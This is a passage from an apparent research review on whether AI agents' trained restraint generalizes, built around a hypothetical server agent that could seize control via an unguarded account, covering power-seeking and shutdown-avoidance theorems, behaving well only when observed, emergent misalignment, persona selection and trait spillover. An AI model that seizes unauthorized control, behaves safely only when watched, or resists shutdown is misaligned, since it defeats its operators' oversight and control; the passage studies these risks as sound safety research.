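Three quantities matter most: $\cos\theta$ measures how far the pretrained features reach outside the span of the training inputs, $\delta$ measures how wrong the readout was at the start, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The others are the number of features $k$, the size of the correct weights $w_\star$, and $\sigma_{\min}$, the spread of the new inputs in the direction where they vary least. When the pretrained features are perfect, $\epsilon$ is zero and the bound is positive, but training only the readout would reach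 zero error. So a network can start with the right features for a new case and still respond wrongly, purely because of how it was fine-tuned on the old cases.

They then tested ten shifts in image recognition. In one, a classifier trained on black bears and sloth bears had to recognize brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning everything gave higher average accuracy than training only the readout on images like the training images (85.1% against 82.9%), but lower accuracy on the shifted ones (59.3% against 66.2%). It was more accurate on only two of the ten shifts, where the new images closely resembled the old. Training the readout first and then everything did better than either method on both kinds of images, at 85.7% and 68.9%. This fits the theorem, since a readout that starts out nearly right makes $\delta$ small.

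Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved, and these results match the theory less closely. On the animal dataset that includes the bears, the average movement was 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for the shifted ones. Features moved less for the shifted images, as predicted, but still almost 90% as much, whereas in the linear model they don't move at all in directions outside the training span. Real images share too many features for a clean division between what training changed and what it didn't, and the same is very likely true of text.

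For the server agent, this means that post-training on chat and coding could change what it does with the account, even though no training example resembled that situation. The result gives no reason to expect a change towards restraint. The theorem applies only loosely to language models, because it concerns squared error in a linear network and its large $\delta$ comes from a readout that starts at random or at zero. A language model starts post-training with a working readout, but pretraining fitted that readout to continue text, not to leave accounts alone.

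Real networks can also have a feature for the combination itself, with its own weight. Suppose a fourth feature, "this is a chance to take over", turns on only when a rule is violated and the gain of control exceeds some threshold. The mild example, with a gain of 0.2, falls below that threshold, so it forces the third weight to zero as before but leaves the fourth unchanged. If the fourth weight was 2.5 after pretraining, the score on the account returns to +1.5. If the fourth feature instead grew smoothly with the gain, the mild example would have corrected its weight too. Whether training on mild cases covers the severe one therefore depends on whether the model represents a takeover as a larger version of the mild case or as a separate kind of thing.

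### Rules that fit the same training

Gradient descent picks one of many sets of weights that fit the data, and the data alone can't justify the choice. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make this precise by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are $n$ possible situations and $k$ possible responses, and training covers $m$ of the situations, then $k^{n-m}$ different rules agree with the training data. For any situation outside training, these rules are split equally among the responses. If the agent can only take the account or leave it, half of the rules that fit post-training perfectly have the agent take it.

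We expect a learner to treat some rules as more likely than others. Ebtekar and colleagues use the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these values, and almost everyone would guess the one that returns its input, which gives 0 for 0. But the remainder when $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19 fits just as well and gives 9 for 0. To prefer the first function, a learner needs some bias from before it saw the data.

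The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support predicting that the remaining emeralds are green and predicting that they are blue.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to AI safety. Take any condition $E$ that holds throughout training and stops holding once the model is in use, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who rewards safe responses is rewarding saferous responses to exactly the same degree. In terms of probabilities, both hypotheses predict the training data $D$ equally well, so the data leave the odds between them where they were:

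$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid D)}{P(\text{saferous} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{saferous})}$$

More data of the same kind don't help. (Ebtekar and colleagues add that most jailbreaks can be seen as a way of introducing such an $E$.)

The natural reply is that "saferous" is a contrived rule, and that networks tend to learn simpler ones. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of this reply. They favour accessible rules, meaning those a short program can express given all the information the learner already has. If $E$ is an arbitrary date, the program for the saferous rule has to specify it, which makes that program longer than the one for the safe rule without fitting the data any better.

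This helps much less with the conditions that matter for the server agent. "Behave when someone can tell" is a short rule that any reader of novels would recognize, and it is hardly less accessible than "behave". Ebtekar and colleagues also prove their main result only for predicting sequences with probabilities, and for an ideal learner that no computer could run. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover settings where the learner must commit to one action, and they describe the evidence that real networks share the bias as preliminary.

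The linear model shows what gradient descent does with such a choice. Let the features now be "ordinary task", "rule violation" and "rule violation that someone can detect". The training targets are +1 for (1, 0, 0) and −1 for (1, 1, 1), because someone could detect every violation in training. If all the weights start at zero, they end at 1, −1 and −1, so the restraint is split evenly between the general feature and the narrow one. A violation that nobody can detect, (1, 1, 0), therefore scores exactly 0, on the border between acting and declining.

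If the two violation features start with pretrained weights $p$ (general) and $q$ (narrow), the score on the undetectable violation ends at $(p - q)/2$. The agent declines only if $p$ is lower than $q$, that is, if pretraining had already set it against rule violations in general more than against detectable ones in particular. So in this model, whether the agent ends up safe or dangerous depends on the preference it had before post-training, and no amount of this kind of post-training changes that.

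### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar ask the corresponding question about goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent trained with rewards learns a goal of its own, which they model as a reward for each state of its environment. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every goal for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

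Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state that it never visited in training, where it can shut down or carry on, and prove that most compatible goals favour carrying on:

1. The values that a goal assigns to unvisited states made no difference to the rewards in training. Swapping those values among unvisited states therefore gives another compatible goal.
2. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to one of these recurrent states, with later visits discounted.
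3. If a goal favours shutdown, then $r_{\text{off}} \ge V\, r_{\text{rec}}$, where $r_{\text{off}}$ and $r_{\text{rec}}$ are the values of the shutdown state and the recurrent state. When $V$ is greater than 1, shutdown must have the higher value.
4. Swap the two values. The recurrent state now has the higher value, and the agent can collect it more than once, so the new goal favours carrying on.
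5. With $n$ such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different counterparts that don't. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore favour carrying on.

With nine recurrent states, that is at least 90%. The agent needn't value survival for its own sake, since shutdown is only one of many states a goal might favour.

The theorem concerns shutdown, and leaving the account alone doesn't shut the server agent down. To apply the argument to the account, someone would also have to show that controlling the servers gives the agent access to many more recurrent states than it would otherwise have. That is plausible if the control lasts.

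The discount factor, which sets how much the agent values the future, has to be high enough to make $V$ greater than 1. For a state that the agent reaches on the tenth step and can then stay in forever, a factor of about 0.82 is enough. If reaching the state takes a hundred steps, the factor has to be about 0.97. Post-training mostly rewards language models for tasks that end, and an agent that cared only about the current task would have little use for lasting control. But training on short tasks doesn't rule out a longer-term goal, by the same reasoning as for safe responses. A high enough discount factor also becomes more plausible as developers train agents on longer tasks.

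Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. Whether this holds for a language model depends on what counts as a state. If a state is the entire text in front of the model, the assumption is nearly always true, because every long job produces a new text. But the text only grows, so there are no recurrent states and the theorem gives no result. If a state is instead the condition of the servers, the agent can return to earlier states repeatedly. But then it can also leave the account alone and return to ordinary maintenance, which training covered, so the assumption fails.

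The first step of the proof seems to need the further condition that the agent couldn't have reached the unvisited state from the situations in training. If it could have, raising that state's value might make heading there the better choice, and the agent's actual behaviour would then be evidence against the goal. So restraint would be some evidence about the goals of an agent that really could have taken over during training and knew it, but no evidence about the goals of the agent that repaired software five hundred times without noticing the faulty permission.

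The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the simplifications they would like others to relax, and gradient descent clearly doesn't pick at random. In the linear examples it ends at the compatible weights nearest to the pretrained ones, so counting all the compatible weights is little help in predicting where it ends. If pretraining on human writing leaves a model mostly inclined to respect other people's control over their own systems, the true probability of a takeover could be far below the estimate from counting, and if it leaves the model inclined the other way, the probability could be higher. It is also unclear whether language models have a single goal that a list of rewards could describe.

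*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about systems that only make predictions. To cause serious harm, such a system would have to give many false assurances of safety, across many queries and users, all consistent with each other and with a cover story. Predictors that do this should be rare among those that fit the training data about equally well, unless training selects for them. The paper argues that training is unlikely to do so because its objective does not depend on a prediction's consequences.

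This supports Krakovna and Kramar's critics only in part. The server agent isn't a disinterested predictor, since its post-training rewards it for the results of its actions. It also needs much less coordination, because taking the account might require just a few commands. But keeping control of the servers undetected would take sustained deception of the kind the paper expects to be rare.

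## When does a trained response spread to situations outside the training data?

In the linear model, training on minor rule violations changed what the agent did with the account because the two situations shared features. Some researchers think that shared features will account for most of the spread in real models too. If training attached a negative response to a model's concept of taking control without permission, then every situation that activates the concept should trigger the response, including situations that no developer thought of. On this view, the server agent leaves the account alone because it recognizes a chance to take control without permission, even though the account looks nothing like the spare permissions it learned to decline.

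A trained response spreads to a new situation only if training attached it to the concept the model recognizes there, rather than to a narrower one such as "violation that someone can detect", and if the response outweighs whatever else the situation activates. A model can recognize the concept without either condition being met, so the disagreement is about how often both are met in practice.

### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

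In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares claims that capabilities generalize better than alignment. He expects that some team will eventually build a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, and that its good behaviour won't extend as far.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the reverse. His central claim is that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so a model's judgement should remain reliable in situations where its abilities no longer are. He gives several reasons:

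- Developers often post-train a model against a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. The reward model is often a small add-on, sometimes a single linear layer on top of features that the main model already computes, and it works well without much effort.
- Complexity theory has many results in which checking a solution takes far less work than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
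- Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are any good at getting it.
- A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad, and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such safe default.

Millidge adds that people write about their values constantly, so a model learns them in pretraining with almost no extra work. Steven Byrnes (2025) summarizes the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*: if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet. An aversion to unauthorized control could then cover ways of taking control that nobody has invented yet.

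Most of these reasons support the claim that the server agent will judge the account correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that it will leave the account alone. Millidge started from a remark in a paper on training methods that reward models usually generalize better than the policies they train (the policy is the part that acts). If so, there must be situations in which the reward model would correctly score an action as bad and the policy would take it anyway. The reward model can correct the policy during training, but nothing corrects the policy when it finds the account on a real server.

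The argument is stronger for an agent that plans, because it evaluates the outcomes of its options before it picks one. If it applies the same judgement to those outcomes, it gives a plan to take over the servers a low score and drops it. Millidge thinks it is trivial to get a planning agent to pursue a specified value, but he writes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts directly from learned tendencies. A language model that reasons before it acts probably does some planning and also acts partly from learned tendencies.

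### Concepts that arrive before the motives

Carlsmith's claim that early human concepts are likely to shape a model's motives is partly supported by a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but it couldn't give them a desire for genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. It produced a taste for sugar and an interest in sex instead. Post-training can attach a response to a concept the model already has, so it doesn't need a substitute.

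Byrnes uses the same history as a warning. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans to spread their genes, tested them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns today. In the test environment, liking sweet food and sex led to roughly the behaviour she wanted. Humans have since invented ice cream and contraception. Their abilities still work in the modern world, but their desires no longer match her goal.

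People now have the concept of genetic fitness, but hardly any of them have started to care about it. Biologists who understand it well still use contraception. This counts against a reply Carlsmith can make, that evolution had to work with substitutes for fitness and AI developers don't. The same point is the standard objection to the view that recognition is enough, often phrased as "the genie knows but doesn't care."

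*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reason why the gap would persist. Suppose that training leaves a model with the false rule that logarithms almost always start with the digit 2. When the model uses the rule in code that simulates a bridge in a storm, the code gives nonsense, and the model tracks down the mistake. Suppose instead that training for kindness leaves a model with a mixture of kindness and a desire to make people depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but no code will fail because of it, and whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on what else the model values. Similarly, an agent that learned to refrain from taking control only when someone could tell would never get an error message about that rule.

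Four replies seem worth weighing:

- A model could want to have the values its trainers intended, and would then have a reason to correct the others. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* grants this, but points out that training would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to win out over the rest.
- Carlsmith thinks that safety needs less than correct values. A model only has to reject the dangerous options it actually meets, for whatever mixture of reasons. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, and they are still reliable enough for many uses outside their training data.
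- Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their models continuously. Byrnes takes this seriously, but it doesn't help with an account that nobody monitors.
- Carlsmith also complains that people count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

Carlsmith's complaint seems fair. The objection proves that it's possible to know something without caring about it, as humans sometimes do, but not how often this happens in language models after post-training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls for models that behave well for the right reasons, so that developers can be confident about cases they can't check. Researchers can at least use training experiments to measure how far a response spreads, and sometimes to find out why.

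### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers to medical questions has a similar effect.

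Training on one kind of case can change a model's response in cases that share almost nothing with it on the surface. Two variations help to explain when this happens. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The spread must therefore depend on what writing such code means in that context, not on the code alone. In the other variation, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. According to Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the model was then misaligned only when the trigger appeared. A response can therefore spread across many topics and still depend on a single condition. Similarly, a model might show restraint across many topics, but only when someone can tell what it is doing.

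Wang and colleagues later studied the internals of versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that had become misaligned in this way. Several features had become more active, and the one they called the "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. Chen and colleagues found similar directions in models' activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training examples could move a model along these directions, and so could instructions or examples in the prompt.

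The linear model gives a simple reason why a change in such a feature has broad effects. Most features are active only in some situations, but a feature for what kind of character is speaking can be active in everything the model writes. If fine-tuning raises that feature by $\Delta f_p$, the tendency towards an action $a$ changes by

$$\Delta s_a(x) = w_{a,p}\,\Delta f_p$$

in every situation $x$. The weights $w_{a,p}$ come mostly from pretraining, where the model learned what malicious people tend to do. Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't have to teach the model anything about world domination. It only has to raise the feature.

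### A character that supplies the response

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general theory of post-training. They argue that a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters in pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. One can therefore predict the effect of training on a response by asking what sort of character would give it, since the training should make the Assistant more like that character in every situation.

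The theory explains some odd results. Models trained to use archaic bird names also state that the United States has 38 states, presumably because both fit a 19th-century speaker. The theory also explains why it matters whether the user asked for the insecure code. Someone who writes insecure code on request is being helpful, but someone who slips it in unasked probably isn't. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

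In another experiment they cite, a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing this, so the response came only from what the model had learned about the character.

If the theory is right, the server agent's lack of training on unmonitored accounts matters less than it seems to, because the agent will do what its character would do. A model that has learned to play a conscientious, honest professional has already learned from thousands of novels and news stories how such a person treats other people's passwords. Each example of good conduct in post-training is some evidence that the character is conscientious and so would leave the account alone.

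By the same reasoning, it matters which character the model has selected. Training may not have settled this, because a professional who is careful only while supervised would also have declined the spare permissions. The character is also an AI, and many AI systems in fiction set a bad example. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a private thought that began "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI goal. This shows which stories the model draws on when it has to fill in what an AI is like. It isn't evidence that Opus 4 had a secret goal, because the opening almost forces the model to name one.

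Reading about its character can also change what a model learns from post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they first trained on documents describing different principles. This fits the linear model, where the weights before post-training determined which rule the model learned when more than one fit the training data.

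There is better evidence that a trained preference can affect text very unlike the training data. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a probability question, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails means a program to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's text, which it hardly ever does in post-training. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the message that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, whereas the model with only pretraining typically gave each side about even odds.

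This response clearly spread beyond the situations it came from, and in the direction developers would want. The reason is less clear. The Assistant isn't speaking in the user's message, so perhaps its traits affect everything the model writes, or perhaps the model as a whole has acquired the preference. Marks and colleagues leave this open, and they are unsure how complete their theory is. On one view they discuss, the underlying network has no goals of its own and only runs the character. On another, the network has goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons, in which case the character's traits would not reliably predict what happens with the account.

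In an intermediate case, the network might learn a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Post-training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both behaviors earn the reward, but only the lying Alice is likely to lie about other things.

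Post-training may also hold the character only weakly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al.) describes a direction in activation space that shows how Assistant-like a model currently is, and concludes that post-training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant's region. Emotional conversations, for instance, can move a model away from that region, and a long, strange job might do the same to the server agent.

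### Measuring how far traits spill over

Surprising examples make a poor basis for prediction, because researchers publish the ones that surprised them. Hunter and colleagues tried to measure the spread systematically. They chose 24 traits, including honesty and humility, cooperation, narcissism, self-preservation and power-seeking. They increased one trait at a time and measured what happened to the other 23. They did this with three models (two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one of which had only been through pretraining, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B), and used four methods:

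- an instruction in the system prompt to show the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 such examples
- reinforcement learning, with a score for the trait as the reward

Only the two training methods change the model's weights.

Each trait had at least 100 test questions, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues had filtered the questions to remove those that obviously tested two traits at once. They define the spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ as

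$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\overline{\ell}_B(\text{after raising } A) - \overline{\ell}_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bar is an average over the test questions, and $\sigma_B$ is the spread of $\ell$ across all versions of the model. A spillover of 1 is therefore one standard deviation. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 1 to 5 points counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. For a trait that is nearly absent at the start, a large spillover can still mean a small change in the answers.

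In the 237 runs that changed the targeted trait, the effect on other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the target (median ratio 0.27). The ratio was similar for every method, and runs with stronger effects on the target also had larger effects on other traits. So trained responses spread to cases the training didn't target, but more weakly.

However, the ratio ignores the direction of each change and overstates how much spreads because of the trait itself. It counts random differences between runs as spillover, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also fine-tuned the models on examples that targeted no particular trait. For the post-trained Qwen model, this alone moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

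They then compared ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's forecasts and the measured results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
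| The average effect of fine-tuning that model on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in its best conditions | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between the traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The spillover in the opposite direction, from $B$ to $A$ | 0.18 |

The best forecast comes from running the same training on other models, but even a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in rank. Part of that correlation may also come from the data. All three models trained on the same 50 answers per trait, so any unintended cues in those answers would have pushed them in the same direction. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the data's contribution from the rest.

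Forecasts based on reasoning were much less accurate than forecasts based on measurement. Hunter and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the definitions, the test questions, the scoring rules and a range of theories to work from, including the theory that fine-tuning shifts the Assistant's character. No theory clearly beat simple intuition. The average effect of fine-tuning on the other traits was a better forecast, even though it does not account for which trait the training targeted.

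In the post-trained Qwen model, that average correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its pretrained-only version. Fine-tuning on almost anything thus seems to undo some of what post-training did. On average, the model became less caring towards users (−0.99) and complied with more harmful requests (+0.56). If a company fine-tunes its server agent on its own maintenance records, it may weaken the agent's restraint even if the records contain no bad examples.

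Traits that sound harmless also raised worrying ones. These effects of supervised fine-tuning were positive in all three models:

| Trait that the training increased | Worrying trait that also rose | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
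| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking too. The effect of rule-based ethics is perhaps the most relevant to the server agent. A developer might well train an agent to reason from firm rules so that it respects limits on its authority, but in these models, that training also increased self-preservation. Harmless training raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait.

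A developer could look for such links in reverse, by training a copy of the model to seek power and checking which harmless traits increase too. The correlation of 0.18 in the first table suggests that this wouldn't work for supervised fine-tuning. It worked better for reinforcement learning, where the correlation was 0.56.

The results partly support the persona selection model. Power-seeking rose and fell together with narcissism, claims of superintelligence and risk-taking in all three models, much as a personality trait would. Forecasts from human psychology also predicted fairly well which training would increase power-seeking. But the forecasts for self-preservation correlated slightly negatively with the results (−0.14), and self-preservation didn't cluster with other traits. Cooperation training made models less agreeable, the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Supervised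 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also had noticeably different side effects even when targeting the same trait, which a theory about which character the model plays doesn't explain. Hunter and colleagues call the theory directionally correct but far from exhaustive.

All of these measurements come from short written answers, so a higher score for power-seeking means that a model writes more favourably about gaining power. A model with a high score could still decline to use a real account to gain power, and one with a low score could use it. OpenAI found that training on documents about AI behaviour made no difference on agentic tests, which is a reason not to assume that a model's written answers match its actions.

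The server agent's case is easier in one respect than most of the 24-trait grid, because declining spare permissions and leaving an unguarded account alone are much more closely related than virtue ethics and spite. The restraint is therefore more likely to spread, and in the right direction. But the forecasts that worked best all used measurements of the trait in question, on another model or after other training. For a real opportunity to seize power, a developer would need to observe what another model did with one. Without such a measurement, the developer can only reason about what the agent will do, as Opus 5.5 did when its forecasts reached 0.35.

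## When does a model understand a situation and still lack the trained response?

Trained behaviour often fails to carry over to new cases, but most of these failures are weak evidence about the server agent, because the model may not have recognized the situation. The useful experiments are those in which the model did recognize it, or very probably did, and still didn't respond as its developers intended. There are only a handful, and in nearly all of them one can argue that the recognition was shallower than it looked.

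### The coin

The best-known case comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. They rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's ability to get past obstacles carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

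This resembles the server agent's case only if the game-playing agent recognized the coin, and the evidence for that is weak. The game-playing agent had no pretraining and learned all its features from the game's rewards, which it could collect without telling the coin apart from the wall beside it. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position.

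We can look for recognition in the agent's critic. An agent of this type has two outputs on top of shared layers, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, but a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The agent did pick up misplaced coins somewhat more often than an agent that treated them as invisible would have. But a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an advantage of 3.63% for a standard agent and suggests that it may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

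Goal misgeneralization in this game is easy to fix, but the fix doesn't settle whether the standard agent recognized the coin. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. The extra variety may have given these agents a feature for the coin, or it may have trained a response to a feature that the standard agent also had.

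CoinRun is better evidence about the readout. In one test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. The actor and the critic shared layers and had learned from the same rewards, so common features and training experience don't guarantee that two readouts will respond to the same thing.

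The same paper includes a game, Keys and Chests, in which recognition is a little more plausible. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest requires a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The agent evidently had some representation of keys and chests, since it sought out both. But it had never had spare keys in training, so it may not have represented what made the extra keys worthless.

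### The cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze, and one of these gives much stronger evidence of recognition. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the path to it forked off from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and usually headed for the corner in the rest.

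About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also steer the network towards many chosen squares by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network therefore had a readable representation of the cheese that was active in new positions and could change its behaviour.

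A sceptic could say that the network registered the cheese only weakly when it went to the corner instead. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after accounting for path length. That would fit a signal that fades with distance.

But fading can't easily explain what happened when Mini and colleagues set the activation by hand. The artificial signal had the same strength wherever they placed it, and there was no real cheese in the maze to compete with it. The network still ignored some locations, and they found it harder to redirect the network the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. They also tried adding the difference that cheese makes to the network's activity a second time. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. So beyond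 some point, a stronger representation of the cheese didn't produce a stronger response to it. (Later layers might still have weakened the signal before it could affect the move.)

The maze network isn't quite a case of a missing response, because it did have a trained response to cheese. It had learned to approach both the cheese and the corner, but training never established which should take priority when they conflicted. In the simple sum, the features for both were active, and the corner sometimes contributed more. The server agent could fail in the same way. It might have a real aversion to unauthorized control and a strong tendency to finish jobs quickly, but no training example in which avoiding unauthorized control had to take priority over speed.

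### Judging harm and refusing

The clearest example of a language model separating a concept from a response involves harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that registering a request as harmful and refusing it are distinct inside three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

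A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed markers, which indicate that the request is over and the model's turn has begun. Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity at two positions, the last token of the request and the last of these markers. At both positions, the model has already processed the whole request. For each position they computed the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{HR}}$, and for harmless requests that it accepted, $\mu_{\text{LA}}$. They then scored the activity $h$ on other requests by which average it was closer to:

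$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{HR}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{LA}})$$

The two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a positive score could mean either that the request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it. Requests that the model got wrong help distinguish the two. Llama 3, for example, refused to tell a user the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". Activity on such harmless but refused requests was closer to the harmless average at the end of the request, but closer to the average for refused requests at the last marker. Harmful requests that the model accepted showed the opposite pattern. The models thus mainly represented harm at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later.

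To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction for harm at the end of the request and a direction for refusal at the last marker. Adding either direction to a model's activity on harmless requests could make it refuse them. In Llama 3, the harm direction caused refusals on up to 94% of requests and the refusal direction on up to 100%, but the harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean they were identical.

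This doesn't yet prove that the harm direction represents harm, because it might just be another way to trigger a refusal. To test this, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if not. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding a direction that only triggers refusal should therefore leave the answer at "No", while adding one that makes the model judge the request as harmful should change it to "Certainly". The refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", while the harm direction changed it to "Certainly".

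Refusal can therefore fail while the judgement of harm remains. This happened even in models that researchers had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Their harm scores hardly changed, so the fine-tuning seems to have altered the response but not the concept. We would expect roughly this if most concepts come from pretraining and post-training mostly attaches responses to them.

However, a failure of recognition can explain many of the individual cases. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that labels a request harmful when its average harm score is positive, and tried it on requests that the models had handled wrongly:

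| Model | Harmful requests it accepted: detector says harmful | Harmless requests it refused: detector says harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama 2, nearly all the failures to refuse happened even though the model registered the harm. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the accepted harmful requests looked harmless by this measure. Some of these may be detector errors, since the detector's cutoff of zero is a simple default and it can fail on kinds of requests that it wasn't built from. Still, accepting a harmful request doesn't show that the model recognized the harm. Refusals of harmless requests are clearer evidence of a gap between understanding and response, because in most of them the model seems to have recognized that the request was harmless and refused anyway.

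The harm representation also varied with the kind of harm, while the refusal representation stayed much the same. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. If unauthorized control has its own harm direction, training on other harms may not have linked it to the shared refusal response. The server agent also differs from these models because nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The harm would come from an action the agent came up with, which a representation at the end of a request can't capture.

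### Answering and acting

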